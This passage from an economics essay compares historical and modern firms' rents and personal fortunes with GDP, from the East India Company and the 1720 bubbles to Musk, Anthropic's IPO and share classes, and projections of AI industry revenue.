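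That year the Company ran out of money. Military costs had risen, a famine had devastated Bengal, and shareholders had pushed the dividend up to 12.5% because they expected riches from India. A banking crisis in the summer of 1772 cut off the Company's credit while its warehouses held millions of pounds of unsold tea. The government lent it £1.4 million, about 1% of GDP, and suspended the £400,000 payment. Letting it fail would have endangered its creditors in London, the customs duties on its imports and Britain's hold on Bengal.

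In return, Parliament limited the Company's dividend and passed the Regulating Act of 1773, which set up a governor-general and a supreme court in Bengal. To help the Company sell its tea, Parliament also let it ship the tea directly to the American colonies, which provoked the Boston Tea Party.

The Company's political strength peaked in 1783. Charles James Fox, a minister in the governing coalition, proposed to hand control of it to commissioners named by Parliament. The Company campaigned against the bill, and King George III let it be known that he would regard any lord who voted for the bill as his enemy. The bill failed, the king dismissed the government, and Company money helped the new prime minister, William Pitt, win the election of 1784. Pitt's own India Act then created a Board of Control, run by ministers, which could overrule the Company's directors on war, government and taxes.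 The Company kept its trade and the right to appoint people to jobs in India, so its victory over Fox mainly preserved its patronage.

Merchants in other British ports wanted a share of the trade, and economists had turned against monopolies. In 1813 Parliament opened trade with India to all British merchants but let the Company keep its monopoly of trade with China, which in practice meant tea. This was close to a controlled experiment on the source of the Company's rent. *Affairs of the East India Company*, in the Journal of the House of Lords, reprints the results the Company had to report to Parliament in 1830, covering the ten years to 1829. In that period the Company sold goods from China for £36.0 million that had cost it £25.7 million, a margin of 29%. It lost £2.0 million on trade with India, where it now had competitors.

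The loss depends partly on the exchange rate used in the accounts, which officials had fixed. At market rates, the Indian trade would have made a profit of £456,000 over ten years, about 2% of sales. The Company also used Indian goods to send tax money to London, so it had a reason to keep trading at a loss. At either rate, almost all the trading profit came from the monopoly. Total profit, including smaller routes, averaged £0.7 million a year at the official rate and £1.1 million at the market rate. Neither figure deducts a normal return on capital.

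Parliament ended the China monopoly in 1833 and made the Company stop trading. It continued to govern India on the state's behalf until the Crown took over in 1858, after a large part of the Company's army rebelled in 1857. The 1833 Act guaranteed shareholders dividends of £630,000 a year out of Indian taxes, and in 1874 the government bought them out for £12 million, twice the face value of their stock.

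### Was the Dutch East India Company worth trillions?

A chart that has circulated online since 2017 ranks the Dutch East India Company as the most valuable firm in history, at $7.9 trillion in today's money, which would be far above Nvidia's peak. The figure is usually traced to a market value of 78 million guilders in 1637.

The Dutch East India Company was powerful. The Dutch parliament chartered it in 1602 and let it make treaties and wage war in Asia, and its directors came from the merchant families that ran the Dutch cities. Over its life it paid an average dividend of about 18% on 6.4 million guilders of capital, or 1.2 million guilders a year. Dutch GDP in the mid-seventeenth century was perhaps 200 million guilders, so the average dividend was around 0.6% of GDP.

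The starting figure of 78 million guilders is too high. Global Financial Data, using an exchange rate of $4.60 to the pound, values the company at $10 million in 1640, or about 23 million guilders. The shares rose to more than ten times face value only in the bubble of 1720, so the 78 million is probably the company's value in that year.

The conversion adds a much larger error. Dividing $7.9 trillion by 78 million gives about $100,000 per guilder. A Dutch labourer earned roughly one guilder a day, so at this rate he would have earned more than $25 million a year.

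| Method | One guilder of 1637 in today's money | 78 million guilders |
|---|---|---|
| Prices of everyday goods | about $15 | $1.2 billion |
| Wages | about $250 | $20 billion |
| Same share of Dutch GDP | about $7,000 | $500 billion |
| The chart | about $100,000 | $7.9 trillion |

These conversions are rough, but none comes near the chart's figure. The third is the most relevant to a firm's weight in its economy, and it puts the 1640 value of 23 million guilders at about $150 billion. That is generous, because the Dutch economy has grown enormously.

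Compound growth can produce a number like the chart's. Seventy-eight million guilders was about $34 million at the old exchange rate. At 3.3% annual growth, that would become nearly $8 trillion after 380 years, but at 2.3% it would reach only about $190 billion, roughly a fortieth as much.

The English East India Company was worth less than £10 million in the 1750s and 1760s, since it had £3.2 million of stock, which traded at less than three times face value. Asia Business Daily's *The Era of Mega-Corporations Bigger Than Nations* makes the same kind of error when it puts the Company's peak market value in the mid-eighteenth century at £30–40 million, or 0.4% of world GDP. Global Financial Data lists the Bank of England as the world's most valuable company in 1770, at about £15 million.

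The Dutch company kept operating after it stopped making a profit. Global Financial Data blames its collapse on borrowing instead of issuing new shares, which left it with debts it could not sustain. Losses in a war with Britain in the 1780s added to those debts, and the Dutch state took the company over at the end of the century.

### The bubbles of 1720

The South Sea Company, founded in London in 1711, held a monopoly on British trade with Spanish America, but that trade stayed small. The company mainly took over government debt from investors in exchange for its own shares, and the government paid it interest on the debt. In early 1720 it had about £11.7 million of stock and received about £0.6 million a year in interest. That was a normal return on lending to the government, so the company earned almost no rent.

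In 1720 the South Sea Company won the right to take over most of the remaining national debt, and its £100 shares rose from £128 in January to more than £900 in the summer. The company was then worth over £100 million, more than a year's British GDP. By the formula for valuing rent, if investors required a 5% return and expected no growth, justifying that price would have taken income of at least £5 million a year, which was over 6% of GDP and more than eight times the company's actual income. The shares were back below £200 by the end of the year. Global Financial Data values the company at £22 million in 1720, close to its value after the crash.

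In France, the Scottish financier John Law went further. His Compagnie des Indes, better known as the Mississippi Company, acquired France's colonial trade monopolies, the mint and the collection of taxes, and it too took over the national debt. Law became finance minister in January 1720, when the company's 500-livre shares were selling for about 10,000 livres, and fled the country that December. Global Financial Data values the company at £48 million, more than twice as much as the South Sea Company.

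The South Sea Company's high share price helped it gain political influence even without rents to support that price. The company gave ministers and courtiers stock that they did not have to pay for and could "sell" back at a profit if the price rose, so it paid nothing upfront for the bribes. After the crash, Parliament expelled the Chancellor of the Exchequer, John Aislabie, and confiscated most of the directors' property. The company survived for more than a century as a holder of government debt.

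### Giants of small economies

| Firm and year | Revenue / GDP | Profit / GDP | Value / GDP | What government did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aramco, 2024 | 35% | 8.4% | 140% | Bought it by 1980 |
| United Fruit in Guatemala, 1950 | no figure | about 9% (worldwide profit) | no figure | Took land in 1953, lost it in a coup |
| Samsung Electronics, 2025 | 12.5% | 1.7% | 27% | Jailed and later pardoned its head |
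| Nokia, 2000 | 22% | 2.9% | over 200% | Accommodated it |

Like Apple's ratio, these ratios compare a company's worldwide figures with one country's GDP. This distorts the ratio most for United Fruit, which also grew bananas in Honduras, Costa Rica and several other countries.

**Aramco** began as an American company. Standard Oil of California won a concession to look for oil in Saudi Arabia in 1933, and by 1948 it owned Aramco jointly with Texaco and two companies that, like itself, descended from Standard Oil. In 1950 the king demanded half the profits. The owners agreed at little cost, because the United States let them subtract the payments from their American taxes. The Saudi government bought a quarter of Aramco in 1973, raised its stake to 60% in 1974 and had paid for the rest by 1980. The American companies received compensation and went on buying the oil.

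Most of Aramco's income is rent in the strict sense, because Saudi oil costs far less to produce than it sells for. *Aramco and the Saudi Government Budget*, from AGSI, a Washington research institute on the Gulf states, explains how the state collects it. The company pays a royalty on each barrel, then 50% income tax on its oil production business, then dividends, of which the government receives 81.5% directly. The royalty is 15% of the first $70 of the price, 45% of the next $30 and 80% of anything above $100. If oil sells for $101 instead of $100, the state takes 80 cents of the extra dollar in royalty and 10 cents in tax. If Aramco pays out the remaining 10 cents as dividends, the government gets about 8 cents of that too.

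In 2024 these payments came to roughly $200 billion, or 16% of GDP. Aramco also sold fuel cheaply inside the country, and the state compensated it with a tax deduction worth another 3.5% of GDP, bringing the total to almost a fifth of GDP. Part of that is a normal return on the state's investment, but the remaining rent would still be many times larger, relative to GDP, than any American firm's.

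**United Fruit**, a Boston company, was the largest landowner in Guatemala. It controlled the main railway and the only Atlantic port, so competitors had to ship through it. Its worldwide profit in 1950 was about $65 million, roughly twice the Guatemalan government's revenue. In 1952 Guatemala's elected president, Jacobo Árbenz, introduced a land reform that took uncultivated land from large estates, and most of United Fruit's land was uncultivated. For one large tract, the government offered about $630,000 in bonds, the value the company had declared for tax. The US State Department demanded nearly $16 million on the company's behalf.

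In June 1954 a force that the CIA had armed and trained overthrew Árbenz, and the new government returned the land. United Fruit had lobbied hard in Washington, and the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had been a partner at a law firm that worked for it. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, because the Eisenhower administration also feared communism in Guatemala and might have acted anyway. The week after the coup, the Justice Department sued United Fruit for monopolising the banana trade, which supports the view that the company's influence mattered less. In 1958 United Fruit agreed to create a competitor out of its own business, and it left Guatemala in 1972.

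**Samsung** Electronics, the largest part of South Korea's biggest family-controlled business group, had revenue of 334 trillion won and a profit of 45 trillion won in 2025. Its main products are phones and memory chips, and AI data centres have made memory scarce. Its operating profit in the last quarter of 2025 was 20 trillion won. A full year at that rate would be about 3% of South Korea's GDP. Profits in 2026 will almost certainly be higher still, but they depend on the price of memory, which has collapsed after earlier booms.

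South Korean presidents have repeatedly pardoned Samsung's leaders after courts convicted them. Lee Kun-hee, the chairman, received a suspended sentence for tax evasion and a pardon in 2009, officially so that he could help South Korea win its bid to host the Winter Olympics. His son, Lee Jae-yong, went to prison for bribing President Park Geun-hye and her confidante while he was trying to secure control of the group. The bribes came to about 8.7 billion won, a tiny fraction of Samsung's annual profit. Park lost her office and went to prison. The government pardoned Lee Jae-yong in 2022, citing the needs of the economy. The family has still had to pay about 12 trillion won in inheritance tax, which weakened its control of the group more than the criminal cases did.

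**Nokia** made the most popular mobile phones in the world in 2000, when its profit of €3.9 billion equaled about 2.9% of Finland's GDP of about €136 billion. At their peak that year, its shares were worth more than twice Finland's GDP. Between 1998 and 2007 Nokia paid as much as 23% of Finland's corporate tax and accounted for about a quarter of the country's economic growth. In 2009 Parliament passed a law, nicknamed "Lex Nokia", that let employers examine records of staff emails to catch leaks of secrets. A newspaper reported that Nokia had threatened to leave the country unless the law passed, which the company denied. No Finnish government tried to break Nokia up. Apple and Google ended its dominance within a few years, and it sold its phone business to Microsoft in 2014.

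### Foreign, armed, or the state's main taxpayer

A foreign firm is subject to two governments, and its size relative to the host economy is a poor guide to its influence at home. United Fruit's profit was about 9% of Guatemala's GDP but only 0.02% of America's. The four American owners of Aramco were far larger companies with a far more valuable concession, yet Washington did not overthrow the Saudi king for taking it, as it had overthrown Guatemala's president. Saudi Arabia was an ally, it paid compensation, and its oil was hard to replace. Guatemala's bananas could be grown in many other places, and its president was close to communists.

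Resentment is also stronger when the owners live abroad, because the rent leaves the country. Governments can win support by taking it back from owners who cannot vote. A domestic giant like Nokia pays wages to voters and taxes to their government, and many voters own its shares through pension funds.

The East India Company's army let it raise its own income without asking Parliament, which no other firm discussed here could do. By the 1850s it had around 300,000 soldiers, more than the British army at home, according to Asia Business Daily. The army protected the company much less from London than from Indian rulers, because its charter, credit and shareholders were all in Britain. The army also used up most of the money it collected.

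When a firm supplies much of the state's revenue, the government cannot punish it without cutting its own income, which helped to save the East India Company in 1772. Where the rent is large and easy to locate, as with oil, governments have usually taken ownership of the firm, and the firm's leverage then passes to whoever runs the state. AGSI reports that oil supplied 88% of Saudi government revenue in 2014 and 63% over the three years to 2024, so the Saudi budget still moves with the oil price even though the government owns most of the company. Finland never owned Nokia, and when the phone business failed, the state had no claim on the firm's past profits beyond the tax already paid.

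## The largest personal fortunes

A personal fortune can reach several percent of GDP, even though no large American firm's yearly profit has passed half a percent. This is possible because the owner of a private firm can collect decades of rent at once by selling shares to people who expect the rent to come. The Saudi state instead collects Aramco's rent year by year, as royalties, taxes and dividends.

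### From rent to fortune

The rule used for the Walton family, market value times the owner's stake (*k*), can be joined to the formula for valuing a growing rent, *R*/(*r* − *g*), with *R* measured after tax. The only addition is the capital that investors have put in, *K*, which earns a normal return and so is worth about what it cost:

fortune = *k* × (*K* + *R*/(*r* − *g*))

Anthropic, for example, began trading on 19 November 2026. Its closing price that day, $97.17 a share, made it worth $1.27 trillion (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*). By the next afternoon the price was about $85 and the company was worth around $1.1 trillion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*). Each of the seven founders owned about 1.8% of it, worth $20 billion.

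The formula also gives expected rent from market value. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, and the share sale raised up to $93.5 billion more. Subtracting this cash from Anthropic's market value leaves nearly $900 billion for future rent. If investors require an 8% return and expect 5% growth, they expect rent of about $26 billion in the coming year, or 0.08% of US GDP. Anthropic's cash flow in the first half of 2026 was $3.9 billion, before subtracting a normal return. Most of each founder's $20 billion therefore reflects rent that Anthropic has yet to earn.

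If investors came to expect 4% growth instead of 5%, the rent would lose a quarter of its value and each founder would lose about $4 billion. US GDP has been growing at roughly 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, so anyone who uses that figure is assuming that Anthropic's rent will remain the same share of GDP forever.

A founder's fortune depends as much on their stake in the firm as on the firm's rent. The AI firm in the worked example had rent of 0.12% of GDP, which on the same assumptions is worth 4% of a year's GDP. A founder with 1.8% of that firm would have a fortune of 0.07% of GDP, and a founder with 48% would have 1.9%. AI firms need a lot of outside money, so their founders tend to end up nearer the lower figure. At Anthropic, for example, Amazon and Google together hold shares worth $316 billion, more than twice the founders' combined $142 billion.

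Corporate tax also affects the result. The US government took about half of corporate profits after the Second World War, and the federal rate is now 21%, the economist Gabriel Zucman explains in Paul Krugman's *Talking Again With Gabriel Zucman* (2026). Shareholders now keep 79 cents of each dollar of profit instead of about 50, which makes the same pre-tax rent worth about 58% more to them if *r* and *g* are unchanged.

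### Carnegie, Rockefeller and Musk

| Person and date | Fortune | Relative to US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Carnegie, 1901 | $250 million | 1.1% |
| John D. Rockefeller, 1913 | $900 million | 2.3% |
| Elon Musk, April 2025 | $342 billion | 1.1% |
| Elon Musk, June 2026 | $1.32 trillion | about 4% |
| Elon Musk, August 2026 | under $700 billion | under 2.2% |
| Elon Musk, 8 October 2026 | $1.02 trillion | 3.1% |
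| Elon Musk, 3 December 2026 | over $900 billion | about 2.7% |

The percentages for 1901, 1913 and October 2026 come from MarketWatch's *Elon Musk is now richer than any American ever* (2026). The others are estimates of Musk's wealth divided by GDP at about the same time.

Carnegie's figure is the most reliable because a buyer paid it, although historians dispute the exact amount. He sold his steel company to J. P. Morgan for bonds, so he lost nothing when US Steel's common shares collapsed over the next three years. Adjusted for consumer prices, his fortune would be about $6.8 billion today, according to Fortune (2026). As a share of GDP, it would equal $355 billion today, which is the better measure of power.

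Musk's wealth is mostly shares in Tesla and SpaceX, which launches rockets, runs a satellite network and has an AI business. His fortune peaked after SpaceX went public in June 2026. By August it had fallen by almost half and was smaller relative to GDP than Rockefeller's had been in 1913. By October it was back above $1 trillion. On 3 December, NEWSru.co.il's *BBI* (2026) reported it at over $900 billion on the Bloomberg Billionaires Index, the same index that MarketWatch used. National output barely changed over those six months, so nearly all the movement in his fortune relative to GDP came from share prices.

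The record is also very new. As late as July 2025, Krugman wrote that Rockefeller had probably been richer than Musk, in an article on the website of the Stone Center (2025), an inequality research center at the City University of New York.

### Why estimates of Rockefeller's fortune differ

MarketWatch divided Rockefeller's 1913 fortune, $900 million according to his biographer Ron Chernow, by that year's GDP of about $39.5 billion, which gives about 2.3%. American Heritage's *An Astor Ball For All Time* (2026) puts the fortune at about 1.5% of national output. That figure comes from a ranking that measured each fortune at its owner's death and added back gifts to charity. Rockefeller had given away most of his money or passed it to his son by the time he died in 1937. The total was then around $1.4 billion, over 50% more than in 1913, but the economy had more than doubled.

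The choice of year can matter almost as much. Forbes published its first list of the richest Americans in 1918 and estimated Rockefeller's fortune at $1.2 billion, a third more than in 1913. That was only about 1.6% of GDP, because nominal GDP had nearly doubled, partly through wartime inflation.

Rockefeller's fortune could have reached 2.3% of GDP in 1913, even though Standard Oil was worth about 1.8% in 1909–10 and he owned only about a quarter of it. Shares in the successor companies rose steeply after the 1911 breakup, and he had large investments outside oil. The evidence supports a range of 1.5% to 2.3% better than any single figure. Musk's fortune was above that range in December but within it in August.

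### What a fortune divided by GDP can show

Zucman defends dividing fortunes by GDP, even though a fortune is a stock and GDP is a flow, because the ratio measures how much of a year's output the very rich could in principle buy. The 20 richest Americans own 2% to 2.2% of the country's household wealth, an amount equal to 12% to 13% of GDP.

The owners of the largest fortunes could not in practice convert all their shares into cash at full market value, because a sale on that scale would push down the share price and tax would take part of the proceeds. But they can also pay with shares. SpaceX agreed to buy the company behind Cursor, a programming tool, for $60 billion entirely in its own stock, and the deal used only 2% of SpaceX's market value, according to *La fortuna de Musk haría sonrojarse a Rockefeller* (Cyran, 2026).

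We can compare a fortune with GDP by estimating what its owner could spend each year without using it up. At 4% a year, $900 billion would provide $36 billion, or 0.11% of GDP. That is close to Standard Oil's probable rent in its best year.

The ratio of a fortune to GDP is also a poor measure of how concentrated wealth is. American households together owned 2 to 2.5 times GDP in 1980 and own more than 5 times GDP now, so a person whose share of the nation's wealth stayed the same would have seen their fortune double relative to GDP. Dividing by total wealth avoids this problem. *From the First Forbes Rich List to the Last* (Lord 2014) puts national wealth in 1918 at about $250 billion, so Rockefeller's $1.2 billion was 0.48% of it. The figures in *Buffett, Huang and the Billionaire Era* (Rattner 2026) imply that household wealth is now about $185 trillion, so Musk's $900 billion is 0.49%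 of it. The two totals are defined slightly differently, but by this measure Musk and Rockefeller are about level.

Rattner's comparison with 1918 also depends on the denominator. He reports that the four richest Americans, whom he lists as Musk, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Larry Page of Google and the computer maker Michael Dell, hold a larger share of the economy than the 30 richest did in 1918. Those 30 had $3.68 billion, about 4.8% of GDP. Rattner's four had $1.7 trillion, or 5.2%, on the Forbes estimates for 1 December in InternetUA's *Маск збільшив статки до $890 млрд* (2026). Relative to total wealth, however, the 30 richest of 1918 held the larger share, 1.47% against 0.9%.

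But the population has more than tripled since 1918, so four people are a much smaller part of it today. Krugman's *Meet the New Bosses, Worse Than the Old Bosses* (2026) therefore compares the richest 5 Americans of 1918 with the richest 15 of 2025. The 15 had more wealth relative to both GDP and total wealth, even before SpaceX went public. Lord made the same adjustment in 2014 and found that the three richest Americans together held only about half of Rockefeller's share of national wealth, but Musk now holds about as large a share as Rockefeller did.

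### Do such fortunes threaten democracy?

In a column summarised in Raw Story's *Economist warns Musk's trillionaire fortune is a 'grave threat' to democracy worldwide* (2026), Zucman argues that a fortune like Musk's brings power to stifle competition, shape public debate and influence policy, and that the owner's character makes little difference. The rich can buy media companies and pay for campaigns and think tanks. Politicians then protect their wealth, so the rich have more to spend. Zucman (2026), *J’ai une bonne nouvelle à vous annoncer*, calculates that the richest 0.0001% of the world's households owned wealth equal to 3% of world GDP in 1987 and own 17% now. Zucman (2026), *We Need to Tax Billionaires*, proposes that people with more than $100 million pay at least 2% of their wealth in tax each year. For Musk that would be about $18 billion a year at December's prices.

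Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick reply that billionaires get too much attention. In *The Everywhere Millionaire*, they count some 3 million wealthy owners of small businesses, who together have more than thirteen times the wealth of the 400 people on the Forbes list. Krugman (2026) answers in *Elon Musk Shows Us Why Oligarchy is a Danger* that those 400 own only about 4% of American wealth, but 300 billionaires made 19% of reported federal campaign contributions in 2024.

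That is good evidence that billionaires' share of political influence exceeds their share of wealth, but weaker evidence that a larger fortune brings more influence. Musk spent nearly $300 million on the 2024 campaign, roughly 0.1% of what he owned at the time, and someone with a hundredth of his fortune could have afforded it. How much the very rich give depends mostly on how much they care about politics. The size of a fortune matters more for very large purchases, such as Musk's purchase of Twitter for $44 billion in 2022, which few other people could have made.

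Large political donations can also fail to win elections. Krugman reported in October that Musk was giving even more to help Republicans in the 2026 midterms than he had in 2024, and predicted that they would probably lose badly anyway. They lost both houses of Congress. Krugman attributes this to the president's unusual unpopularity, and in a closer year the same money might have decided some races. He also says that in 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, killed a bill to protect children on social media. If he is right, Zuckerberg's control of Meta probably mattered more than his personal fortune.

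### Shares and votes

Carnegie had a huge fortune after 1901 but no steel company to run. Many founders today instead keep control of their companies through special shares that carry extra votes. Zuckerberg owns about an eighth of Meta but has a majority of the votes. According to filings from before SpaceX went public, Musk held a little over 40% of its equity and almost 80% of its votes. His current 48.4% stake in SpaceX includes options and performance awards that he has not yet earned, and estimates of his wealth usually exclude the unearned awards. He owns 20% of Tesla, where every share has one vote, so he needs the support of other shareholders.

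Anthropic separates money from votes more completely. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts five classes of stock, only one of which the public can buy. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes them as follows:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share | Yes |
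| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Almost none | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On a few matters | None |
| F (a single share) | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors | None |

The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in Anthropic. The founders' single Class F share decides general shareholder votes, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company in practice, and notes that they and the employees can together overrule the Trust. According to Lichtenberg, the founders' extra votes end once fewer than three founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days.

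At the late-November price, the seven founders owned about 13% of Anthropic. They have made pledges, which are not legally binding, to give away 80% of their shares. If they all did so, they would keep under 3% of the company, worth about $28 billion or 0.09% of GDP. They would still have 50.1% of the votes in a firm worth more than 3% of GDP. Zucman writes that great wealth is above all control over large companies. Anthropic's founders have that control with fortunes that are small compared with Rockefeller's or Musk's.

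Their votes do not entitle them to any more of the profits. Each Class A or Class N share has an equal claim on any dividend, so about 87% would go to other investors. But the Trust elects most of the board, which decides whether to pay a dividend or spend the money on research, compute or lobbying.

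## Estimating total spending on AI and one firm's revenue

The money a board like Anthropic's can spend depends first on the firm's revenue. In the formula, the AI spending share (*A*) times the firm's share (*s*) gives that revenue relative to GDP. Analysts estimate this ratio in two ways. The trend method extends recent growth. The wage-bill method starts with what people worldwide are paid for their work, then estimates how much of that work AI could do and at what price. Extending Anthropic's revenue growth to 2030 gives 0.6% to 16% of US GDP, depending on the growth rate assumed. A wage-bill calculation by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives 9%, without a date.

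### What AI firms earn today

Anthropic's figures are the most reliable because it had to file accounts before selling shares to the public. Its revenue was $4.6 billion in all of 2025, then $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, slightly more than the $16.8 billion newspapers reported in October.

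Press reports more often quote Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which reached about $81 billion on 31 October. According to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026), the company multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and one month of subscription fees by 12, then adds the results. For example, $5 billion in usage fees and $1.33 billion in subscription fees would give $65 billion plus $16 billion, or $81 billion. Every extra $100 million in usage fees during those 28 days adds $1.3 billion to the total, so one busy month can raise the figure a lot. The data are internal and no outsider has verified them, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026).

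The $81 billion run rate equals about 0.25% of US GDP. Four times the third quarter's revenue is $68 billion, or 0.2%. Like Apple's ratio, both percentages compare worldwide sales with one country's output. The run rate is 0.07% of world GDP, which is about $120 trillion.

OpenAI's figures are less certain. Its run-rate rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). In October the Financial Times cut its estimate of OpenAI's run-rate from about $68 billion to $50 billion and blamed a miscalculation, according to *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026).

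The two firms also count sales differently. Many customers buy AI models through a cloud company, which keeps part of the payment. According to You and Bye, if a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and OpenAI would record $80. This makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI than it is, but it doesn't affect either firm's rent in dollars, because Anthropic later subtracts the $20 as a cost.

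For the whole market, You and Bye cite an estimate by Exponential View, a research newsletter, that spending on generative AI is approaching $200 billion a year. That makes *A* about 0.17% for the world as a whole. Other estimates differ enormously. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* lists four published figures for 2025:

| Source | What it counts | 2025 total |
|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | US companies' spending on generative AI | $37 billion |
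| Sum of sellers' run-rates | Worldwide sales that sellers have disclosed | $100–135 billion |
| IDC | Worldwide spending on "AI solutions" | $307 billion |
| Gartner | All worldwide AI spending | $1,478 billion |

Gartner's total includes servers, chips and phones with AI features. Much of that equipment is an input to the AI services that other firms sell, so adding it to their sales counts the same output twice. Exponential View's estimate removes this double counting and is the best match for *A*.

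### Extending the trend

The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024 and grew more than fourfold in 2025. Between January and August 2026, it rose from $30 billion to $105 billion.

Anthropic's growth has since slowed. Its revenue rose 144% ($6.8 billion) in the second quarter and 47% ($5.4 billion) in the third. Henry Blodget, a former Wall Street analyst, estimated from the quarterly totals that monthly revenue hardly rose between July and September (Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*). Mowshowitz thought rivals' models had improved faster than Anthropic's for a while and mentioned claims of a seasonal dip, but expected growth to pick up again. Price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

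Ehsan calculates that the run-rate was about $71 billion at the end of September, which means it rose by $10 billion, or 14%, in October. At that pace, it would grow almost fivefold in a year. It had risen only 9% over the previous two months, a pace of about 70% a year. Anthropic warned investors that run-rate growth would slow, possibly sharply.

*Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) runs into the same difficulty with the quarterly accounts. It estimates next year's revenue at about $82 billion if the third quarter's slowdown continues, and at $193 billion using the slowest of eight growth rates measured in the filing. The October data make the low estimate less likely, since Anthropic would have to stop growing almost at once to end up there.

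Anthropic projects $190–200 billion of revenue in 2028, according to a Reuters report cited in Gizmodo's *Anthropic to Tell Investors It Has Potential Revenue*. Reaching the middle of that range would require growth of about 70% a year from October's level and would put revenue at a little over 0.5% of US GDP. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market'*, describes a similar target of close to $200 billion, but for the end of the decade, which would require growth of less than 30% a year. Both reports date from August, before the slowdown and October's jump.

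Three simple assumptions show how much the growth rate matters over four years. The table starts from $81 billion in October 2026 and assumes US GDP grows 5% a year, to about $40.5 trillion.

| Growth of Anthropic's revenue | Run-rate in October 2030 | Relative to US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 30% every year | $231 billion | 0.6% |
| 100%, then 50%, then 25% twice | $380 billion | 0.9% |
| Triples every year | $6.6 trillion | 16% |

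Growth of 30% a year is the median for the large firms that Epoch AI studied, described below. The middle row follows the slowdown that You and Bye describe as natural for a maturing industry, and it would leave Anthropic smaller relative to GDP than Apple is today (1.4%). The bottom row assumes that growth at 2025's pace or slower continues for four more years. You and Bye calculate that if the whole industry's revenue tripled every year, it would match today's world economy in about six years. They call this calculation very naive, and use it to show that AI revenue growth will either slow within six years or reshape the economy. GDP would certainly not be growing at 5% in the bottom row, so the 16% is only rough.

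### How rarely firms have grown this fast

In 2025 OpenAI was projecting that its revenue would grow from $13 billion that year to $100 billion in 2028. Epoch AI looked for a company that had gone from about $10 billion to $100 billion in three years and found none. Over the past fifty years, seven American companies had made the same climb within about a decade:

| Company | Years from about $10 billion to $100 billion |
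|---|---|
| Tesla, Meta | 7 |
| Nvidia, Apple, Amazon | 8 |
| Walmart | 9 |
| Google | 10 |

Outside the United States, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, took five years. Doubling revenue in a single year from a base above $10 billion was almost as rare. Nvidia did it twice, the drug maker Gilead did it in 2014 with a cure for hepatitis C, and the gas exporter Cheniere did it in 2022 when gas prices soared. Revenue at Gilead and Cheniere then levelled off and fell over the next two years.

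Epoch AI had no complete database to search and relied largely on AI models to find candidates, with spot checks by hand. It also left out growth through mergers, such as the one that created US Steel. A fixed dollar threshold gets easier to reach as the economy grows, which may be why six of the seven companies passed $100 billion within the past fifteen years.

Even so, Anthropic has already broken the pattern. Its run-rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and nine times that by October 2026. If its 2027 revenue is about a quarter higher than October's run-rate, its annual revenue will have grown from under $5 billion to about $100 billion in two years. OpenAI also seems to be at least on schedule. Its 2025 plan implied revenue of about $30 billion in 2026, and its run-rate was above $40 billion by August.

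A forecaster who relied on the historical record at the start of 2026 would therefore have been badly wrong about Anthropic. The record is more useful for predicting later growth, because companies with revenue of several hundred billion dollars have grown slowly. Walmart, for instance, now grows about as fast as the economy. Whether AI firms will do the same depends on why their revenue has grown. You and Bye distinguish the spread of existing models to more customers, which slows after a few years, from improvements in the models, which bring in new uses. They suggest that revenue may have jumped in 2026 because coding agents (AI systems that carry out programming tasks on their own) became reliable enough to use in late 2025. ChatGPT's launch had a similar effect, with more than tenfold growth in 2023 and slower growth in 2024. Growth should fade if no comparable improvement follows, but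 there could be several more jumps if AI becomes reliable at other office work.

They also think that if the two firms' combined revenue passed $300 billion a year by August 2027 and models then never improved again, wider adoption would still make AI a trillion-dollar industry. That would be nearly 1% of today's world GDP.

### Starting from the wage bill

Amodei's calculation is in a footnote to his essay on the risks of AI (Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*). The world pays about $60 trillion a year for labour, roughly half of world GDP. If AI does the work for 20% of what people cost, buyers spend $12 trillion on it. A company with 25% of that market has revenue of $3 trillion:

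$60 trillion × 0.20 × 0.25 = $3 trillion

That is 5% of the wage bill, 2.5% of world GDP and 9% of US GDP. None of the eight American giants had revenue above 2.3% of GDP. Amodei uses the number in a warning that wealth could become concentrated enough to damage democracy, so he isn't trying to attract investors with it.

Amodei applies the 20% to the whole $60 trillion, which assumes, though he doesn't say so, that AI does all the work people are now paid for. If AI does only a fraction *f* of that work, measured by what people earn for it, then *A* for the world is the labour share (one-half) times *f* times 0.20. Each 10% of work that moves to AI therefore adds 1% of GDP to AI spending.

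| Work that AI does (*f*) | AI spending | Share of world GDP | Firm with 25% of it | Firm's revenue relative to US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | $0.2 trillion | 0.17% | $50 billion | 0.15% |
| 10% | $1.2 trillion | 1% | $300 billion | 0.9% |
| 30% | $3.6 trillion | 3% | $900 billion | 2.7% |
| 100% | $12 trillion | 10% | $3 trillion | 9% |

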